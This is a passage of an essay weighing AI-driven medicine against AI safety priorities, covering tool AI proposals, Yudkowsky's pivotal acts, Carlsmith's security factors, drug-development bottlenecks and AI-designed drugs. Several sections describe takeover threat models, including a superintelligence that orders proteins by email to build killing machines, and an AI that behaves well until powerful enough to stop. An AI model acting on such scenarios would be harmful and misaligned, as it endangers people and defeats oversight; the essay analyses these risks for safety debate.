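AlphaFold has changed what structural biologists do without replacing them. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that research on proteins with no known structure rose by 23 to 32 percent relative to research on solved ones, according to a summary by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project. Laboratory researchers now spend 40 percent of their time determining structures, down from 47 percent.

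The shape of a protein still reveals little about what goes wrong in a patient. Tumours, for example, release proteins that prepare other organs for the cancer's arrival. A writer for Transformer argues that perfectly predicting every protein's shape would bring researchers little closer to understanding why this happens or how to stop it. Problems about single molecules are the easiest for AI and the furthest from the diseases that kill most people. The writer also says that no drug labelled as an AI discovery has reached the market, though, as with halicin, that may only reflect how long drugs take to get there.

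### Building tools and holding back superintelligence

Some of Javorsky's colleagues have turned the case for tools into a policy proposal. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was calling for "Tool AI" in place of general AI by November 2024, according to the institute's newsletter. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports that he distinguishes between skill in a particular domain, generality and autonomy. He regards systems with one or two of these abilities, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, as controllable tools, but thinks a system with all three could replace people altogether. He wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists can show that it is safe and the public accepts it.

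In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Tegmark argued that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before releasing their products, as drug companies do. He thinks they would then compete to cure cancer instead of racing to replace humans.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and another co-founder of the institute, gives a more detailed version in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He would limit the computing power available for building AI and give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks that people can build general AI later, once they can do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit.

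The number of lives lost by holding back general AI depends on how much the tools could do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI medicine would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, and that tools alone would prevent 80 percent of them. Holding back general AI for ten years would then lose 60 million lives, and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.73 percentage points. If tools could prevent only 20 percent of the deaths, the same delay would lose 240 million lives and would have to cut the risk by at least 2.9 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might accept either trade, but the second requires much more confidence that the ten years would be used well.

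Javorsky claims that her approach avoids the systemic risks of superintelligence while keeping the benefits. Aguirre is more careful. He accepts that powerful tools could put many people out of work or help people make chemical weapons, and his answer to whether society can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe".

### When a general model runs the tools

Javorsky and Amodei agree more than they appear to. She wants funding for new ways of measuring biology, and most of the great discoveries on his list are new ways of measuring or changing it. They disagree about how much AI could help invent such methods, and about whether Amodei's virtual biologist could obtain the missing data.

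Suppose researchers want a blood test for early pancreatic cancer and have 10,000 stored samples, all from patients already diagnosed with the disease. A narrow tool could learn to recognise the cancer in those samples but might not learn to detect its early stages. A biologist would see the problem and look for blood that people gave years before they became ill. UK Biobank, a British project that has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, might have it. If it did, the biologist's idea could save a decade. If nobody had stored such blood, an AI system would have to get someone to collect it, then wait as long as human researchers would to see which donors developed the cancer.

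An AI that does a biologist's whole job differs in kind from a tool that analyses whatever data it receives. But a competent human epidemiologist would also have thought of using the older blood samples. Javorsky would probably say that the world has plenty of epidemiologists but too few stored samples. For Amodei to be right, AI would have to get around missing data in ways that good human researchers overlook.

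Narrow tools are also getting harder to define. A general model can operate a protein predictor much as a person does, by submitting a sequence, reading the result and choosing what to try next, and developers increasingly connect models to scientific software in this way. The predictor is still narrow, but the combined system may have all three abilities that worry Tegmark. Aguirre would allow some combinations like this, provided no component came close to general AI and people could monitor how the parts worked together. He wants humans to make the important decisions and developers to quantify the chance that the system exceeds its limits.

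Because biology experiments are slow, part of that condition may be easy to meet. If each experiment takes two weeks, an hour of human review before the next one hardly slows the project. An organisation with 1,000 such projects would need about 13 full-time reviewers. It would be much harder to make sure the reviewers understood what they were approving.

### What would count as evidence

It would be good evidence for the virtual biologist if a general AI system picked its own question and invented a way to measure something that specialists had failed to measure, and other laboratories confirmed the result. Several such results in different areas of biology would be much better evidence than one. A successful drug from an AI system would not settle much, because both sides expect AI to help find drugs, so how the system found it would matter more.

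Javorsky's view would be better supported if ordinary machine learning, applied to large new datasets, were enough to produce reliable early tests or surrogate endpoints. It would also be better supported if general AI systems designed many more drugs but patients saw little benefit, because the drugs failed in Phase II as often as before or because companies saw no profit in finishing the trials.

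A funder could learn even more by giving two groups of good biologists the same budget, samples and specialised tools, and giving one group a general AI system as well. If the group with general AI made several times as many discoveries that held up, specialised tools alone would not be enough. If the two groups did about equally well because both spent most of their time waiting for cells to grow, Javorsky would be right about the bottleneck.

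## The case that other jobs must come before medicine

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect it to cure diseases eventually but think medicine is the wrong first job for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the first aligned system must stop everyone else from building an unaligned one, which would otherwise kill everyone, including any patients AI had cured. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, thinks people should use early AI labour to make later AI safer. If that labour is scarce, using it for medicine leaves less for safety work.

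### A cure would not stop the next developer

Yudkowsky's argument starts from competition. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone, he argues that weaker and weaker groups will become able to build dangerous systems, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five more groups to have this ability within two years of the first. In his view, if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

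Suppose a company builds the first aligned system of this power, sets it to work on cancer, and cures it. Five other developers still have their own systems. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent, and curing cancer does not lower it. The cure would probably not reach patients in time either. Yudkowsky expects the next developer to build a comparable system within six months to three years, while drugs typically spend seven years or more in trials and review.

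He concludes that the first aligned system has to perform a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an unsafe system. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how powerful the system would have to be, but he does not recommend it, and whether anyone could rightfully do it is a separate problem. He therefore sets a low standard for alignment, and would accept a system that could do the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

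The term "pivotal act" comes from a 2015 page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, many people later picked up the term without reading its definition. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves it for actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its list of events that do not qualify includes curing cancer, proving a famous mathematical conjecture and making a billion dollars on the stock market. The page compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black one is a disaster. Curing cancer does not change which ace comes up, and even a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would not count as pivotal, although it would be highly desirable.

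Such strictness is needed because people can connect almost any project to the survival of humanity if they try. An advocate of medicine could say that healthier countries grow faster, richer countries are friendlier to each other, and friendlier countries are less likely to race to build AI. All of this may be true, but medicine would be one small influence among hundreds.

### Why a weak system would not do

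Yudkowsky thinks no AI system weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act and then move on to curing diseases. If a weak system could perform such an act, people could probably do it today without AI. They cannot, because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The system would therefore have to devise a plan that people could not, and he doubts that people could check such a plan before carrying it out. A system that clever would be dangerous unless its builders had succeeded in making it safe.

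He says people often ask why developers don't just use AI for some particular job that seems safe. He usually answers either that the job needs more powerful thinking than it appears to, or that doing it will not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

A narrow tool like AlphaFold is safe enough, but it does nothing to stop other developers from building dangerous AI. Amodei's virtual biologist wouldn't stop them either, and it might be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. On Yudkowsky's view, a company that built one would take most of the risk of a pivotal act without getting its protection against other developers.

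The claim that an AI that excels at biology would also be dangerous is open to doubt. Yudkowsky thinks that problem-solving ability spreads, so that developers cannot build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post on LessWrong, rejects this, at least for current AI, because companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills and their systems improve at those skills much faster than at others. A commenter replied that such training gets a system only slightly ahead of its general level, and that models trained as software engineers also become better lawyers. If the post is right, developers might be able to train a brilliant AI biologist that was mediocre at hacking and manipulation, and therefore much safer to use. Neither side had figures for how much of the improvement carries over to other skills.

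Yudkowsky's argument is also more compatible with using AI for medicine than it seems. If the first systems are too weak for any pivotal act, the argument gives no reason to keep them away from medicine, since he objects that weak systems can't prevent disaster. If they are strong enough, medicine could come right after the pivotal act. On the earlier figures, a pivotal act that delayed all of AI's medical benefits by a year would lose 30 million lives, compared with an expected loss of about 3.4 billion from a 41 percent chance of extinction.

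If Yudkowsky's premises are right, the pivotal act should clearly come before medicine. His most doubtful premise seems to be that a single AI system has to carry it out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, suggests in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would be harder to coordinate but would involve less extreme risks. If treaties, inspections and laws could hold back unsafe developers, the first aligned system would not need to, and it could start working on cancer.

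### Biology that might count

Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes some biology. Making people more intelligent would count if the best enhanced humans became significantly smarter than anyone now alive. A widely used gene therapy that raised everyone to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. An expensive treatment that added five IQ points and did not work reliably on people who were already very clever would not count.

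The hope behind human enhancement is that much cleverer people could work out how to align AI. They would also start with ordinary human motives, which is a considerable advantage over an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) says that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, favour a global pause in AI development followed by human enhancement. It also mentions a possible narrow "scientist AI" that would help with brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer.

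These projects would need much of the same genetics and neuroscience as medicine, and probably many of the same tools. But they would be slow. Children born from enhanced embryos, for example, would need about 20 years to grow up and start work. Enhancement therefore makes sense as a safety plan mainly if a long pause comes first.

### Carlsmith's security factors

Carlsmith's case does not require a single enormous act. He imagines that each AI developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or used so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build or use safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and he names three "security factors" that help.

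- Safety progress extends the range. Researchers might learn to control an AI system's motives better, or make the world harder for a rogue system to attack.
- Risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the range are, for example through tests for dangerous abilities and forecasts of what the next model will be able to do.
- Capability restraint is the ability to slow down or stop when the next step would be unsafe. It could come from a company's own caution, limits on chips, international agreements or law.

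In his next essay, "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to strengthen these factors. He is particularly interested in AI systems that do alignment research, because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow" (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, 2026).

He instead puts health under "backdrop capacity", a catch-all for how well a society works, which also covers wealth, education and the quality of institutions. He thinks backdrop capacity strengthens all three factors, though sometimes indirectly. If AI halved deaths from heart disease, some safety researchers would live longer and governments might have more money to spend. But nobody would have learned how to tell whether a model was lying, or how to check that another country was keeping a treaty.

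Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on the walls. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint means staying put until the way is clear. In this comparison, medicine keeps the explorers healthy, which is worth having, but they still need safety progress to deal with the slime.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computing power

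Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power to use in the year before a much more capable system arrives. Each unit used for alignment research cuts the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, equivalent to saving 1.64 million lives. After 60 units, the researchers run out of useful things to try. Each unit used for medicine saves 200,000 lives by bringing cures forward. After 30 units, the AI systems are just waiting for laboratory results. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the best division changes.

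| Units available | Alignment research | Medicine | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 50, but people can check only 25 units of alignment work | 25 | 25 | 0 |

With 50 units, each unit given to medicine would lose about eight times as many lives as it saved. With 90 or more, there is no conflict because both jobs get everything they can use. The conflict shrinks sooner if something other than computing power limits alignment research, as in the last row.

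Medicine should get the first unit only if a unit of alignment research would cut the risk by less than about 0.0024 points. Someone might believe this because, for instance, they think today's kind of AI cannot do useful alignment research.

In practice, returns would probably decline gradually instead of stopping suddenly, which supports giving medicine some of the computing power. Suppose that for both jobs the benefit grows with the square root of computing power, so that four times as much power gives twice the benefit. Even if alignment research did three times as much good as medicine with the same computing power, the best division would be 90 percent to alignment and 10 percent to medicine, because the first few units of medical work would do more good than the last few units of alignment work.

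### Whether AI labour is scarce

If powerful AI arrives as Amodei describes it, a developer could run millions of copies. AI researchers could still be scarce, even though a trained model is easy to copy, because each copy needs chips and a company cannot get many more chips within a few weeks. The conflict between jobs would therefore be sharpest just after a new system appeared. It might ease as the company added chips, unless safety research needed more of them too.

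One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that many kinds of automated safety research need much less computing power than research on making AI more capable, so AI systems can make more attempts for the same money, and that the published results of automated safety research are already stronger. If so, a company could do plenty of safety research and still have chips left for biology. A reply objects that these results are not typical of the work needed to align superintelligence. Another commenter says current models are poor at conceptual research, where answers are hard to verify.

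If the sceptics are right, good judgement is scarcer than chips, and running another 10,000 copies of a system that lacks it may achieve little. Some of those chips might as well go to biology, where an experiment will eventually show whether an idea is wrong.

Carlsmith's other concern is that even if AI systems do most of the alignment work, it matters how long they have to do it. But medical research can go on during the same months, so it competes with alignment work for chips and the attention of the people in charge rather than for time.

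Carlsmith's priorities are a reason to object to medical work only when it uses chips that would otherwise have gone to safety research. A company that uses most of its computing power to sell coding assistants could move some of that power to medicine without cutting its safety research.

### What medicine gives back

Medicine might also help the safety work, for example by making restraint more acceptable. Carlsmith thinks that plans to restrain AI are less likely to be adopted if they don't allow for benign uses, and curing diseases is one of the most benign. Voters might tolerate strict limits on general AI more readily if medical AI were still improving. But patients who had seen the first cures might demand that the limits be lifted.

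Bostrom accepts that medicine could also reduce the harm of delay, and Carlsmith makes the same point. Carlsmith assumes an average annual risk of death of 0.75 percent and a 0.1 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On those figures, he thinks another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Cutting deaths by a third would lower the annual risk of death from 0.75 to 0.5 percent. But this matters less to someone who cares mainly about future generations, because cancer drugs would hardly change the 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe.

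The reply that profits from new drugs could pay for safety research is less convincing. The same profits could just as easily pay for training a more dangerous model, which in Carlsmith's terms would push out the frontier rather than the safety range. So they help only if the company has committed to spending them on safety.

Medicine would also give people practice in supervising AI scientists. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. A few years of checking AI-designed experiments would presumably teach people a lot about how AI systems make mistakes, but it would teach them less about a system that deliberately behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. Yudkowsky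 expects many of the worst problems to appear only at dangerous levels of ability.

Vaccines and diagnostics are the best candidates for work that serves both medicine and safety. Carlsmith counts making the world harder to attack as part of safety progress. A test that could identify an unknown virus within days and factories that could produce a vaccine within weeks would help against a natural epidemic, a terrorist's virus or one designed by a rogue AI system, and would also reduce the 0.1 percent.

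They would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who imagines a superintelligence that orders proteins by email, persuades someone to mix them, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. A vaccine factory would be no use against that. But a developer who shared Carlsmith's priorities and still wanted to do some medicine early would have a good reason to work on infectious diseases before cancer.

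## How much of the wait for new science is thinking time

Amodei's forecast, Javorsky's doubts about it and the earlier estimates of lives lost to delay all depend on how much AI could speed up medical progress. That depends on how much of the time in a research project goes to thinking, because AI can shorten thinking more easily than it can shorten a cell culture or a trial.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

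Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years: 4 to find a candidate, 7 in human trials and 1 in regulatory review. If AI makes finding a candidate ten times as fast, that step takes 0.4 years and the whole programme takes 8.4, making it only 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI found the candidate instantly, the programme would still take 8 years, making it 1.5 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the work that takes up a fraction f of the time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Here f is one third, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1.5, however large s is.

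To go ten times as fast, the whole programme would have to take 1.2 years. Finding the candidate would take 0.4 years, leaving 0.8 years for trials and review together.

| Years to find a candidate | Years in trials and review | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | none |
| 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.4 times |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7 times |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 times |

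The last row roughly matches Amodei's view that a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year. Most of the time he expects to save therefore comes from shorter trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to measure a small benefit. But shortening trials would depend on regulators and patients as well as AI.

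The table also slightly overstates how much time AI could save, because the four years before trials are not all thinking time. Chemists have to make the compounds, and researchers have to wait for mice to get ill and then see whether they recover. If this work takes up half of the four years, thinking ten times as fast shortens the programme from 12 years to 10.2.

### More drugs or faster drugs

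AI could also help companies run more programmes at once or pick better candidates, but neither makes any one drug arrive sooner. If a company starts ten programmes that each take 12 years, raising the success rate from 10 to 50 percent gives it five drugs instead of one, but still after 12 years.

The company could also get five drugs at the old success rate by starting 50 programmes, but it would need far more volunteers and money. At the pass rates and direct costs that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated, five approvals require 40 candidates entering Phase I and about $1.6 billion for trials and review. If 84 percent of candidates passed each stage, about half would win approval, so five approvals would require ten candidates and about $0.9 billion.

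For people with a particular disease, choosing better ideas to test can shorten the wait much more than choosing ideas faster. Suppose researchers try one idea at a time, a failure takes 7 years and a success takes 12. At a 10 percent success rate, they fail nine times on average, so patients wait 75 years. At 50 percent, they fail once on average, and patients wait 19 years. Trying several ideas side by side shortens both waits, but people think of many ideas only after an earlier one has failed.

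This is probably the best argument for AI despite the table above. An AI system that can't shorten trials at all could still be very valuable if it stopped companies from running trials of drugs that were never going to work.

### Whether biology is short of ideas

Amodei's claim is about an earlier stage than drug development. He claims that better researchers could make the major discoveries in biology ten times as often. If he is right, biologists must mostly be waiting for ideas.

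Within weeks of that essay, Niko McCarty replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* that many of the bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". McCarty is a founding editor of Asimov Press, which publishes essays about biology. His reply covers only laboratory work on cells, not clinical trials.

Much of that work is waiting. Nearly every project in molecular biology involves cloning, or copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. If a project needs ten week-long rounds of cloning, and the biologist spends a day after each round deciding what to do next, the project takes 80 days. With instant thinking it would take 70.

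A clever researcher might need fewer rounds by testing many designs at once, but this costs more. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene 3,000 letters long. At about 10 cents a letter, that gene costs $300, so the DNA alone for 1,000 designs would cost $300,000. The price per letter is down from about $20 in 2000, but McCarty says it has been flat or rising since 2020.

Experiments also go wrong for reasons that are hard to guess. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse and had a laboratory in London. One of the laboratory's projects kept failing, and the team took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the dishes. An AI system might have thought of the gasket sooner, but it would have needed a person or a very good robot to notice an oily film.

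Biologists also cannot make up for slow experiments with theory. McCarty says nobody really knows whether a gene from a plant will work in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. He would love to see a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but thinks scientists must measure real cells much better before anyone can build one.

All this makes a tenfold speedup harder to believe, but McCarty's own remedies partly support Amodei. One is to replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4. Someone had to think of this swap, which cuts the time a single cell needs to become about 33 million, or 25 doublings, from 8.3 hours to 3.9. McCarty also mentions glycoRNAs, a class of molecules that biologists missed for decades because their standard methods filtered them out. Both glycoRNAs and gene editing with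 CRISPR might have come years earlier if someone had asked the right question.

McCarty thinks that people could solve these problems without AI but would probably solve them faster with it. This view differs considerably from Amodei's, and neither of them has counted how many of the great discoveries were delayed by the lack of an idea and how many by the lack of a measurement.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. CRISPR is also an enzyme system, so this sounds like the kind of discovery Amodei had predicted. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on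 its own?*. If the group is right, people did most of the slow work before Claude became involved. Claude may still have contributed something important, but nobody knows how long the group would have taken without it, so the case is weak evidence for any particular speedup.

### Why better tools did not make drugs cheaper

Amodei also assumes that most other progress in medicine follows from the major discoveries, but the history of the drug industry suggests otherwise.

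*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists improvements in the drug industry's tools. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

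Jack Scannell, who now runs a small biotechnology company, and his co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In an interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says productivity stopped falling around 2010 and has been roughly flat since.

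Scannell gives four causes for the long decline.

- A new drug has to beat all the old ones, many of which are good and now very cheap.
- Regulators have become more careful, especially since the thalidomide disaster, and rarely loosen a rule once they have made it.
- Companies got used to solving problems by spending more.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would improve the chance that a drug works in people.

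More intelligence would not do much about the first three, although the first is partly a result of success. Eroom's law also measures cost, not speed, and costs could in principle have risen without drug development slowing down. So the law does not refute Amodei, but it is a reason for caution about claiming that cures follow from discoveries. During those 60 years, biologists learned to sequence genomes, engineer genes and make antibodies to order, yet the cost of developing a new drug kept rising.

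Scannell and Bosley think the fourth cause matters a great deal. They argue that what counts is predictive validity, meaning how closely a laboratory test's ranking of drug candidates matches the ranking that would result from testing them all in patients. They measure it as a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

A simplified example shows why small differences in the correlation between test scores and true value matter. Suppose a company tests many compounds and picks the one with the best score, and that both scores and true value follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.5, the top-scoring of 10,000 compounds will on average be about as good as the top-scoring of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.6. The effect is larger when tests are less predictive. A company with a correlation of 0.3 would have to test more than 70,000 compounds to do as well as a rival that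 tested 1,000 with a correlation of 0.4. In Scannell and Bosley's fuller model, a change of 0.1 can likewise offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in how many candidates a company can test.

They suggest that the industry's tests have become less valid over time because a good test leads quickly to good drugs, and researchers then lose interest in the disease. The diseases that remain are those with poor tests. They present this as a hypothesis, and it would be difficult to prove because companies rarely find out how valid a test was until years later.

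If they are right, using AI to design molecules faster is a small part of the answer. Scannell told Lubroth that if the biological models behind the data are poor, AI will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more enthusiastic about companies that start with a realistic test and then use AI to run it on more candidates.

He also describes how the chemist Brian Warrington worked with James Black on drugs to reduce stomach acid in the early 1970s. They tested a few compounds at a time in live animals. This was slow and expensive, but each test showed how well the drug reduced acid, how long it stayed in the body and what side effects it had. Later researchers could test far more compounds against an isolated protein, but they often ended up with ones that bound to it very well and failed at everything else.

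Inventing better tests is partly a thinking problem, so AI could help, but researchers still have to check each test against what happens in people. Scannell adds that a company may not earn much from a better test, because once it publishes early trial results, rivals can copy the target without paying for the test that found it.

Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, reaches a similar conclusion about drug development. In a Nature Reviews Drug Discovery paper led by Andreas Bender, he, Scannell and other colleagues compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages, and found that a better success rate around Phase II helped most. But much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because that is where data are available. Researchers already know more than a million such molecules, while only thousands of drugs are on the market.

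Shaywitz also discusses an essay by Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro and expects AI to transform health eventually. She thinks companies are becoming very good at designing drugs but often aim them at the wrong targets. In 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairings involved just 37 targets. She also thinks AI improves fastest where it gets quick and reliable feedback. A compiler reports a programmer's error at once, but a trial may take years to show that a drug has failed, because researchers must wait for a disease such as dementia to progress, and computers can't speed that up.

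Amodei could fairly reply that a country of geniuses would be good at choosing the right lock, which would raise the success rate. But Koller says people do not yet know enough human biology for even a very clever AI to work out the answers from existing knowledge, so the geniuses would have to spend much of their time measuring things.

### What AI-designed drugs have done so far

Rentosertib is probably the best-known drug that AI helped create from the beginning. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, used one program to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs.

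*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing. *AI Meets IPF*, an article from Insilico, gives the company's average for new projects as 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. If that comparison is fair, Insilico saves 17 to 35 months, which would make the 12-year programme 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

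*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the Phase IIa trial, which compared three dosing regimens with a placebo. The trial had 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* (2025), so each group had about 18 people. They took the drug or placebo for up to 12 weeks and could stay on their usual medicines.

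The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. This is encouraging because existing drugs can only slow the decline, but the trial was small and short, and its purpose was to test safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as well tolerated, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

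A Phase III trial of rentosertib started in September 2026. The plan is for 320 patients to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the main outcome is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, and that all 47 centres are in China. The investigators in the earlier trial, however, had asked for patients from around the globe, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

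In a September announcement from Insilico Medicine (2026), Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, says he expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030. The time the company saved at the start is useful, but patients still have to take the drug for a year before anyone knows whether it works. Xu also says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If rentosertib succeeds, that new link would be more interesting than the 18 months, because it would suggest that AI can find new drug targets as well as design drugs for them.

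Insilico also has more drugs in progress at once. By April 2026 regulators had cleared 13 of its programmes for human trials, according to *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (Insilico Medicine, 2026). It will take years to learn how many of these drugs work.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much closer to patients. The drug company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls it "designed with AI", but its target was not new. It blocks the protein TYK2, as does Sotyktu, a pill Bristol Myers Squibb already sells.

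Takeda tested zasocitinib in two Phase III trials against a placebo and apremilast, an older pill. At week 16, 61.3 and 51.9 percent of patients on zasocitinib in the two trials had improved by at least 90 percent, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). The rates were 16.8 and 15.9 percent for apremilast, and 5 and 4 percent for the placebo. In a later trial, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Through week 16, 3.0 percent of patients on zasocitinib had serious adverse events, compared with 1.5 percent on apremilast and under 1 percent on the placebo, according to Takeda (2026).

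The FDA should decide on zasocitinib for psoriasis in the first quarter of 2027, and Takeda has submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients. The results are good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but they do little to show that AI understands disease, because people had already chosen the target. For reasons unrelated to AI, doctors could measure the main results of the psoriasis trials after 16 weeks, while the rentosertib trial needs a year. Skin clears quickly and visibly, but lungs scar slowly.

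Two drugs are too few to show whether AI raises success rates. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues looked at the pipelines of companies that specialise in AI. They found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules (87.5 percent) had succeeded in Phase I, compared with 60 percent in Sertkaya and colleagues' data. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

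These samples are small enough that the results are compatible with true success rates of about 69 to 96 percent in Phase I and about 17 to 69 percent in Phase II. The companies may also have picked easier targets or defined success more generously than others do. If the Phase I rate is real and nothing else changes, the share of drugs that get from Phase I to approval would rise from 12.5 to about 18 percent, based on Sertkaya and colleagues' figures. That would be a good result for a single improvement, but far short of five times as many drugs.

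It also makes sense that AI would help most in Phase I, where many drugs fail because they are toxic or the body handles them badly. These problems depend on the molecule, and chemists have plenty of data on molecules. Phase II instead tests whether the drug's target matters in the disease. Mark Gerstein, a biomedical informatics professor at Yale, said in Cuffari's *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (2026) that the field had not been as successful at discovering drugs as people had hoped.

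### Materials science, where there are no clinical trials

New materials, such as battery electrodes, don't need clinical trials, so if trials were the only thing holding AI back, it should already be transforming materials science.

AI has sped up the search for candidate new materials. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, and they expected about 381,000 of these to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

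Somebody then has to make the materials. At the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software picks the recipes, and robots mix and heat the powders and measure the results. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 430 years to make all 381,000 of DeepMind's candidates, and a hundred such laboratories would need a little over four years.

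Chemists disputed the claim almost at once. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the reported successes and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The lab's software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged, and the critics found that it had often analyzed the patterns poorly.

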